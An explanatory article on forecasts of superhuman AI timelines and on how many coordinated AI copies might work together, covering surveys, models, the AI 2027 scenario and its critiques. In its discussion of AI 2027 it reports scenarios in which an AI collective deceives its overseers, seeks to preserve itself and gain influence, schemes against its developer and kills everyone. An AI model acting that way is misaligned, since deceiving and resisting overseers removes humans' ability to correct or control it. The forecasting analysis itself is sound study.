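# Forecasts of near-term superhuman AI and of coordinated superhuman AI agents

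## What is being forecast, and by what methods

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as matching people at most intellectual work or surpassing the best scientists. Forecasters usually treat takeoff, the time AI would need to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, as a separate question. Opinion on both has changed quickly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who fear a rogue superintelligence used to place the extreme danger perhaps a decade away and now speak of the next few years, though many premises of their arguments remain hotly contested.

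Part of the contest is about the world. Another part comes from people attaching dates to different events, so the events need definitions first.

### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar term and the least exact. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found that it covers a family of related concepts. Their working definition is AI that performs most economically valuable work, across many fields, at or above human level. Other writers require the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, or the ability to choose and pursue complex goals without a person specifying the method.

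The milestone in the large surveys of AI researchers is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey used the same label for a much lower bar, carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical person, so it helps to check how each survey defines the term.

Much of the recent argument about dates uses a series of four milestones, starting with the easiest, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo directs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) sets a test for each milestone, based on what the AI could do if it were placed in the present day.

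| Milestone | What the AI can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of an AI company's coding | With no human coders, and 5% of the company's computing power to run on, the AI gets as much done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of the company's AI research | Its research taste is as good as if every human researcher there were as skilled as the best one |
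| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, and can do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, far better than anyone | It does those same jobs, and its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

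"Research taste" here means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the lowest milestone, the Automated Coder, more plainly. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's earlier work used a more demanding coding milestone, the superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes as doing the best human coder's job, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A forecast made in 2025 for the superhuman coder and one made in 2026 for the Automated Coder are therefore for slightly different milestones.

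The two lower rungs concern only AI development. A system might be able to run a laboratory's research and still do legal work poorly, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call their conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. HLMI fits badly on the ladder because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house and operating on a patient, while TED-AI covers only cognitive work. Definitions of the top rung also differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, which is a much stronger requirement than outperforming the best individual.

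Forecasts also differ in which stage they cover. A forecast may be about when the capability will exist inside one company, when businesses will have put it to wide use, or when it will begin to affect wages and productivity. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

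### What wording did to the 2023 survey

The best demonstration of how much definitions matter is now dated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The question about HLMI went to 1,714 of them. Another 774 answers concerned the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

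Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task (HLMI) by 2047, but a 50% chance that they will be able to do every occupation (full automation) only by 2116. The gap was smaller at the early end, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. These forecasts seem inconsistent, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation.

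Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys as well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they list possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Before answering the occupations question, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last automated, which may have made automation seem harder. Some may have thought of physical work when asked about "occupations" but not "tasks", or forecast adoption despite the instructions. The two questions differ in all these ways at once, so the survey cannot separate the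 explanations.

Wording also affected answers within the HLMI question. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years ("by when is there a 50% chance?"), while the other half received fixed years and supplied probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The date for a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second, or roughly 2040 against 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight and is not reliable to within a decade. Comparisons between survey rounds are more reliable because the wording stayed nearly the same. The HLMI date moved one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047, between 2022 and 2023.

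### Four ways of getting a date

Surveys build forecasts from experts' beliefs. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each person, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves; the "median" in the headlines is the year at which the average curve crosses 50%. An expert panel questions its members repeatedly, which makes changes of mind easier to follow. Neither method shows how respondents reach their judgements. AI researchers know the technology, but few have a track record in forecasting, and one analysis of a small set of old predictions found that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked.

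Prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as Manifold and Metaculus, pool the guesses of anyone who takes part and reward accuracy with money or points. They respond to news within days, whereas a survey may take a year, and they have a good record on well-specified questions about the near future. A question about AGI must specify in advance exactly what will count, and any definition that can be checked is narrower than what most people mean by the word, and therefore easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this probably biases markets toward earlier dates than surveys give. They add that long-range questions attract few traders, since a bet ties up money until the question closes, and that a rich participant can easily move the price in a market with few traders.

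Trend extrapolation uses past data instead of polls. The forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, extends the trend, and finds when it crosses some threshold. Revenue is the simplest example. According to figures used by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading AI companies were taking in about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in six years, around the end of 2031. But every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, and nobody knows what level of revenue would signal AGI.

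An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons face the same two difficulties. They have to decide whether the curve will keep its shape and how long a horizon is enough for the capability they are forecasting. Kokotajlo, for example, wondered whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years.

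In the remaining method, forecasters try to model the causes of progress. The older form of this method was to estimate when computers would match the brain. Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's much more elaborate 2020 version had a median of 2050. These models and their successors track effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 1.5 times a year from better hardware, 2.5 times from rising investment and 3 times from better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year.

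Newer models let research effort determine how fast the software improves. A common form comes from the economics of growth:

growth rate of software efficiency = R / S^β

S is the efficiency already reached, and R is research effort, which depends on researchers, experiments and their quality. If β is above zero, each improvement takes more research than the last, so efficiency grows more and more slowly if research effort stays constant. AI that does research raises R, and growth speeds up if R rises faster than S^β.

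Such a model is useful because its builders have to state their assumptions, but they still have to choose the numbers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures AI abilities, gives an example from the AI Futures Project's model. Changing the parameter that governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The builders' own forecasts can also differ from the model's output. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's settings produced a median of late 2030 for that milestone, but Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032 because the model might contain unknown mistakes and left out possible shortages of data. It therefore matters whether a quoted forecast is the model's output or a builder's own estimate.

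### Most likely year, median and tail

Suppose a forecaster assigns these probabilities to the arrival of some milestone. The numbers are invented.

| Period | Chance of arrival in it | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2050 | 16% | 88% |
| After 2050, or never | 12% | |

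The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027, though the forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total of the probabilities passes 50%. The long run of small probabilities after that is the tail. AI forecasts nearly always stretch further toward later years, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past and can be delayed for a very long time. In December 2025, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085.

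Confusing the median of a forecast with its mode, the single most likely year, has produced false news reports. The AI Futures Project's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), depicts an explosion of AI progress in 2027. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by the time it was published, but the scenario kept the earlier date because 2027 was still his mode, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By January 2026, his median for AGI had moved to the end of 2030. Several newspapers then compared this new median with the old mode, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). His median had moved by about two and a half years, but the comparison made the change look a year longer.

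When growth is exponential, small errors in the estimated rate cause large errors in the forecast date. Genewein and colleagues warn that a median may then be of little use to decision-makers. A planner might care most about the 18% in the table above.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many of the shortest forecasts are conditional. The coding forecast behind *AI 2027*, published in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), assumes no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious supply chain disruption. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The passage, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter thezvi, includes the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

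Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development down, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 30% chance that somebody does. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Removing the condition lowers the forecast from above even odds to below them, although the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. Two people who agree completely about AI can therefore give different dates because they disagree about whether politics will lead to a slowdown.

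A condition also affects how to score the forecast later. If governments order a pause next spring and 2027 ends without the milestone, the November forecast will be untested rather than wrong. That is fair, provided the forecasters have said beforehand how much slowing counts as "substantial". They hope that their condition fails, since they call in the same post for a pause or a large deliberate slowdown.

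### Where forecasters part

Differences in definitions and conditions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 or soon after, and much stronger systems shortly after that. Others expect AI of that kind in the 2030s or nearer the middle of the century. A third group expects change to stay gradual, either because institutions absorb new technology slowly or because present AI lacks abilities that more scale will not supply. They see AI as a "normal technology", with effects about as large as those of the internet or the smartphone.

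A reasonable person would move from one of these positions to another mostly because of evidence on a few questions. Does completing longer tasks and scoring higher on benchmarks mean that AI has greater general ability? How much is AI already speeding up AI research, and would faster research lead to further speedups or run short of computing power and ideas? Can many copies working together do what a single copy cannot? The accuracy of earlier forecasts is relevant to all of these questions. AI companies hold much of the best evidence on the speed of research. When METR published its estimate in November 2026 that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, Anthropic redacted the most important data, as Mother Jones reported.

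## What coordinating many superhuman agents means

Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies, each with its own task. If AI surpasses the best human researchers, many copies will be working at once, which is why people who expect this soon often talk about a workforce, or even a country, of AIs.

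### Where the idea comes from

Much of the vocabulary for this topic comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now across many very general fields. None of these minds has to be smarter than a person. Companies and scientific communities already achieve more than any of their members could alone, and a collective superintelligence would extend that advantage much further.

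The best-known recent description, Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", combines all three. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated the full definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). In his definition, the model is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone for hours, days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or "all work together in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps with some groups fine-tuned for particular jobs.

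In the 2026 essay, Amodei also asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. Fortune (2026) reported this as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. The figure is illustrative, and Amodei does not derive it from a number of chips. He is also imprecise about speed, describing AI systems in the same passage as running hundreds of times faster than people and the country as taking ten actions for each of ours.

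*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of a coding system, Agent-3, at 30 times human speed in March 2027. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at about 50 times human speed. Even slowed to human speed, a single copy would be a better AI researcher than anyone alive. The copies work together as a corporation within OpenBrain and do a year's work every week.

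Genewein and colleagues think a collective of AI agents could reach superintelligence even if no single system ever gets much beyond human level. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would fall short. By their definition, the collective would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They describe several forms a collective might take. An automated corporation could act as a single agent with its own aims. Agents could trade services in a market where prices guide the work and nobody understands the whole system. Or a central planner could direct many copies.

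These forecasts all combine three claims that could be true or false separately: that many copies will exist, that they will work well together, and that they will share goals. AI 2027 separates the first two. Early in the story, OpenBrain has thousands of copies of Agent-2, but large organisations built from them "are not very effective". The company then has to train Agent-3 in teamwork by giving it research problems to solve with a thousand other copies.

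### How many copies, and how fast

The number of copies is the easiest of the three to estimate. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter, meaning each of the network's adjustable numbers that the model uses for that token. With N active parameters, a cluster's output is therefore:

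tokens per second = (chips × useful operations per chip per second) / 2N

A cluster of a million chips, each delivering 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform 2 × 10^20 operations a second. A model with a trillion active parameters (N = 10^12) needs 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the cluster would produce 10^8 tokens a second. That is enough to run a million copies at 100 tokens a second each.

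AI 2027 equates human thinking with about 10 words a second, which is a rough convention. If a token counts as a word, each of the million copies thinks about ten times as fast as a person, the bottom of Amodei's range. Running a million copies at the top of the range, 100 times human speed, would take ten million such chips. Even at the slower speed, a million copies running day and night would produce as much thought as 42 million people working forty-hour weeks. This calculation doesn't measure the quality of the thought or how much of it would repeat the same ideas.

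In theory, the operator can divide the 10^8 tokens in any way, such as ten million copies at human speed or 100,000 copies at a hundred times human speed. On real chips, speeding up the copies reduces their number more than proportionally. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* shows why, using a hypothetical 2027 chip and a model with 10 trillion parameters. To produce each token, the chip has to read the whole model, 5 terabytes, from its memory. One reading can serve many copies, so running them in large batches is more efficient. But the chip must also store and read each copy's working record of its task, about 25 gigabytes for a text of 20,000 tokens. The chip has room for 440 such records. When it is full, it must read 16 terabytes to produce one token for every copy, so at 720 terabytes a second each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

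To make each copy faster, the operator can spread one model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them. The chips then read less data at each step and have ten times the bandwidth, so each copy reaches 1,350 tokens a second. The same thousand chips can run either 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones. The fast copies are 30 times faster, but the cluster's total output is more than 90% lower.

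| Case | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, a million chips | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 million |
| AI 2027, a thousand future chips, most copies | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| AI 2027, the same chips, highest speed | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |
| AI 2027, the leading company in early 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| AI 2027, the same company in late 2027 | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

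The quarterly figures differ somewhat from those in the story, and the early ones look too high. The forecast measures capacity by memory bandwidth alone. At two operations per parameter, generating 69 million tokens a second from a 10-trillion-parameter model would take 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second. The forecast allots this work the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips. AI 2027's *Footnotes* rate each chip at 10^15 operations a second, with 40% of them useful, so together the chips would supply 1.6 × 10^20, about a ninth of what the copies need. The forecast assumes that the model runs with four-bit numbers, which could make the arithmetic up to four times faster, but the chips would still supply only about half of what is needed. The problem disappears by late 2027, when the forecast has the model shrinking to 2 trillion parameters. An error of this size matters little to the argument,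 since 100,000 fast copies would still be a formidable staff, but it shows how much the count depends on the size of a model that nobody has built yet.

Existing hardware could also plausibly run millions of copies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's AI chips could have served between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, which has far fewer active parameters than the trillion assumed above. At 100 tokens a second per copy, that is 5 million to 200 million copies. The range is wide because capacity depends on how much text each copy has to keep in view, which is a lot for an agent in the middle of a long research project. Epoch AI finds that capacity is more than tripling each year, but it estimates that demand could already be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year. A company that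 wanted millions of copies for its own research might therefore have to turn away paying customers.

More copies cannot always substitute for faster ones. If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, even unlimited copies can finish it at most ten times faster, whereas doubling every copy's speed halves all the thinking time. AI 2027 guesses that companies will weigh number and speed about equally through 2027 and then lean towards speed, as each additional copy adds less and less.

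In AI 2027, it takes several copies of Agent-3 to match one sped-up human coder. Its 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, or four copies per coder. A footnote puts the ratio at about eight, which would mean only 25,000 coders. According to the footnote, the eight may really be smaller or specialised models to which Agent-3 delegates subtasks. In that case, a team of narrower systems could look like one superhuman coder from the outside.

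### How agents divide a task today

AI agents already work in teams, usually organized like a small contracting firm. Suppose a company wants to translate a large program into another programming language.

1. One agent, the orchestrator, reads the request and surveys the program. It divides the work into pieces, notes which pieces depend on others, and decides how the finished pieces must fit together.
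2. For each piece that is ready, the orchestrator starts a worker, usually a fresh copy of the same model or a cheaper one. The worker gets written instructions and the files it needs, and starts out knowing nothing else about the project.
3. The workers run at the same time, each on its own version of the files so that nobody overwrites anyone else's changes. Each writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again.
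4. Each worker hands back its code with a short report. It may also add what it has learned to notes that the other workers can read.
5. Automatic tests check the code. Often another copy reviews it too, with instructions to look for faults.
6. The orchestrator merges the code that passes, sends back the code that fails, revises the plan and starts the next round.

The same cycle can repeat within a team. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) imagine an agent that meets a subproblem it can't solve alone and starts its own team, which dissolves once the subproblem is solved.

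Translating a program suits this method unusually well because the program already comes in parts and the original version shows what the right output is. Dividing a research question is harder, because nobody knows at the start what the parts are, and there is no test suite for separating promising ideas from dead ends. A bad initial plan wastes all the work that follows. The short reports are another weak point, because a worker may leave out a detail that another worker needs. Genewein and colleagues note recent studies in which adding agents involves a trade-off between elapsed time and total tokens used. The results depend on how easily the task divides and how the group is organised.

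Agents mostly communicate in text, which carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries about 17 bits, while the model's internal state at each step consists of thousands of numbers. AI 2027 forecasts that by 2027 companies will have models reason directly with those internal states instead of in text, which could carry over a thousand times more information. In this scenario, the agents' memory banks would hold bundles of numbers instead of written notes, and all the agents doing one type of job could share them. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors knew of no leading company that used this method in its best models.

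### What copies have that human teams lack

AI agents have some advantages because they are software. An operator can copy an AI together with its memory, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and can start, stop and resume copies at will. Human managers have to brief their assistants and usually leave something out, whereas a hundred copies of an agent that has just spent a week on a problem could all continue with the same understanding of it. An operator could also train one agent as a specialist and then run ten thousand copies of it.

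The workforce can also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. A company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

Copies can also pool what they learn. When one member of a human team learns something, the others have to learn it from that person. Copies with identical weights can each compute how their experience should change those weights, and the operator can apply the average change to all of them. Genewein and colleagues note, however, that a record of somebody else's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make such decisions.

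They also suggest that copies will need less hierarchy. Large human organisations have layers of management partly because a chief executive can talk to only a few people, whereas an AI in charge might in some sense talk to every employee. This seems overstated for a very large collective. If a million workers each send their leader a report of 1,000 tokens, the leader has a billion tokens to read, far more than current models can take in at once. It would have to rely on summaries or divide the reading among copies of itself, and either would add a layer of management. The collective could still have fewer layers than a human company of the same size, with less delay between them.

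### What copies lack

Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a flaw in a design. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they are copies that miss it because of the same gap in their training, the chance is still close to 10%, so the second and third reviews add almost nothing. Giving the copies different instructions helps a little, but telling a model to be sceptical does not remove the gap in its training.

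Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to many people working in parallel and to the differences between people who specialise. Copying a model easily provides the parallel work, but they consider it an open question whether a group of identical models with different prompts can get the benefits of such differences. They observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, and that the gains of AI teams often come from parallel work.

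A company could create real differences between agents by training separate models, as Amodei's fine-tuned groups would require. But according to Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, developers mostly compete to build one maximally powerful model, and few aim to build a team or community of models that work together.

Evans and colleagues have evidence that differences of perspective matter even inside a single model. When reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems, their written reasoning takes the form of a debate between distinct voices that question and correct one another. The models began doing this when developers rewarded correct answers, though nobody had trained them to debate. Prompting for more debate made their answers more accurate. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that good reasoning is social, and that stronger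 AI will come from groups with a richer mix of perspectives. But if one copy of a model can stage its own debate, a second identical copy may have less to add.

Human teams also start with memory and institutions that would have to be built for agents. An employee remembers last month's project and applies its lessons to the next one. Current models keep fixed weights after training, so a copy retains a lesson only if someone writes it down and gives it to the model again, or later trains the model on it. People also work within contracts, professional standards and courts, which limit the damage that one bad colleague can do, and agents have few equivalents. Genewein and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes how to stop a persuasive error from spreading through a network of agents and how to keep a few corrupted members from misleading the rest.

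### Whether the copies would share goals

Copies of one model start with the same weights and so the same dispositions. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks this makes the number of copies almost irrelevant to who holds power. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined a few companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, and concluded that "there's basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

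AI 2027, the scenario he wrote with Thomas Larsen and three others, takes the same view. By September 2027 its characters say "Agent-4 thinks that" and mean the whole collective. A footnote justifies this usage on the ground that the collective is much more uniform than any human organisation and has hardly any factions. Individual copies do not mind being shut down, because shutdowns are routine and resistance would disrupt the work. But the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, much as companies and bureaucracies do.

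This is a guess about systems that do not exist, and there are reasons to doubt it. Two copies with different instructions and experiences can act quite differently, which is the reason to make one of them the reviewer. AI 2027 also allows for some drift, since its Agent-4 collective goes through about a decade's worth of internal history in two months, enough time for new ideas to arise, spread and change. Amodei warns that the country of geniuses is an imperfect analogy, partly because its inhabitants could have an extremely wide range of motives, from complete obedience to something quite alien.

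Evans and colleagues expect billions of people and far more AI agents to form something like a city rather than a single mind, with institutions holding it together. Their example is a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. On this view an agent's private goals matter less than whether it keeps to its role and whether other agents can check it. But agents need some independence from one another to do this checking, and Amodei doubts that AI systems will have enough. Companies share training methods, and perhaps all their systems will descend from a few base models, so the methods may fail in all of them at once.

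Forecasts differ in how much they depend on the copies having common goals. A forecast of very fast research requires the copies to exist and cooperate, but with no more loyalty to one another than the employees of a well-run company have. A forecast that the copies could seize power as a group requires much stronger common goals, because they would have to stay united when nobody was directing them. The goals they share may also differ from those of the people running them. In AI 2027, the Agent-4 copies cooperate very well and use that ability to scheme against OpenBrain.

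## The case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or soon after

The case for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by about 2027 starts with the AI companies, where AI already writes much of the code and engineers report that it makes them considerably faster. If this continues until AI does all the coding, people will mostly contribute research taste. AI's taste is improving too, and once it equals that of the best human researcher, the company no longer needs human researchers. The argument does not require AI to be good at law or medicine first, because a company could have its automated researchers work on whatever abilities AI still lacks.

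Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known holder of this view, wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that critics had spent ten years naming limits of deep learning that it then overcame. He still found two of the remaining limits plausible, that current models do not keep learning on the job as people do and that they need far more data than a person to learn the same thing. But he doubted that either would stop the automation of research. He thought companies could train models on a much wider range of long tasks, pool the experience of all their deployed agents, and give each agent a large store of files to work from. That might be enough to automate nearly all AI research, and the automated researchers could then look for ways to overcome the two limits.

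The forecast dates come from a scenario and a series of quantitative models, rather than from the evidence above. The AI Futures Project has revised the models several times since April 2025.

### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, opens with agents that can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet but often get it wrong. More specialised agents are starting to change programming and research. By late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres, and its Agent-1 takes about 200 times as much computing to train as GPT-4 did. During 2026 AI takes over more and more of the coding, and China's government brings the country's AI projects together. OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

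The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI deceives the people in charge and eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain regains control of its AI, and a small group of technology executives and US officials ends up with enormous power.

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. This process can make a story more coherent, but it can do little to show that the dates are right. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five possible futures.

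### The objection to the first model

A separate model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic provided the evidence for the dates. The simpler of its two versions used METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. The horizon was then about 15 minutes and doubling roughly every four and a half months. The forecasters extended this trend until the horizon reached a length at which they thought an AI would be a superhuman coder. They gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, which they modelled by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before.

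In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique showing how much that choice decided. If the opening doubling takes T months, and every later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

T × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

months. However large n becomes, the total stays below T / (1 − d). With T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, the limit is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

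The starting horizon does not appear in this formula, so an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The horizon required for a superhuman coder makes little difference either. On this curve, growing from 15 minutes to one working month takes 28 months, and growing from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 37. Raising the requirement 120-fold therefore adds nine months, compared with 31 if the doubling time were steady. Other curves fitted the past data equally well, including one drawn by titotal on which the horizon in 2030 was a few months long.

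The critique also revealed a bug. When titotal ran the model backwards, the results implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier. The program should have used a research speedup from AI of 1.87-fold at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but it used 3.06-fold.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters rejected the verdict that the model was bad, but agreed that many different curves fit the data and that their thinking about the curve's shape had been underdeveloped. Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later. That fix and other corrections, some from a critic named Peter Johnson, together moved the median for a superhuman coder under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

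They still defended the shape of the curve, and even thought they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance. An AI that was better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doublings never reach. They also argued that very long projects mostly test the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one minute to two. As for the nanoseconds, an AI with a far shorter horizon would also be doubling more slowly, so the whole curve should move later.

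This resolves the nanosecond puzzle, but both arguments concern only the general shape of the curve. The value of d, which sets how quickly doublings shorten, remained a guess. Lifland later preferred a central value of 0.92. Under the simple formula above, that small change raises the limit from 45 months to 56. The objection was therefore largely right about the 2025 model. It was weaker as an argument against short timelines in general, because the corrected model still gave a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

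### How the AI Futures Model works

At the end of December 2025, the group replaced the whole model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates a leading company's research. Its inputs are the size of the company's human staff and its computing power, which has to cover training, experiments and running AI workers. The model uses these to calculate how fast software improves, how much effective compute grows, and how capable the company's AI becomes. Many of the parameters in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* are guesses, so the forecasters give each one a range and run the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges.

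The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). In the original version, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizons and guessed how long the horizon would need to be for AI to replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo guessed three years at 80% success. The program converts the required horizon into a required amount of effective compute. The forecast date therefore moves later if the company runs short of chips, investment, electricity or recruits, and earlier if AI is already helping with the research.

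This model still allows superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Removing that growth, with his other settings unchanged, moved Kokotajlo's date for the AC five years later, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, brought the date back to 2030.

In the next stage, AI progresses from the AC to the SAR. The company can write the code for an experiment almost immediately, but it still needs computing power to run the experiment and good judgement to choose it. The model measures research taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland both assume that the best researcher at a company gets about four times as much as the median one. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows,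 and how much a shortage of computing power slows experiments.

After that, AI does all the research, and progress could speed up or slow down. AI with better research taste chooses better experiments, which lead to better AI, but good ideas also become harder to find. In Lifland's central case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get faster instead. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence a few months after SAR to a burst of rapid progress that stalls until the company gets more chips.

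Lifland wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project's site that the speed at which taste improves is the most important setting for takeoff. His median for it was 2.1 on the model's scale, and Kokotajlo's was 3.0. Putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthened the time from the AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. They had very little direct evidence about this speed when they chose their values, so they estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures.

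### How the dates moved
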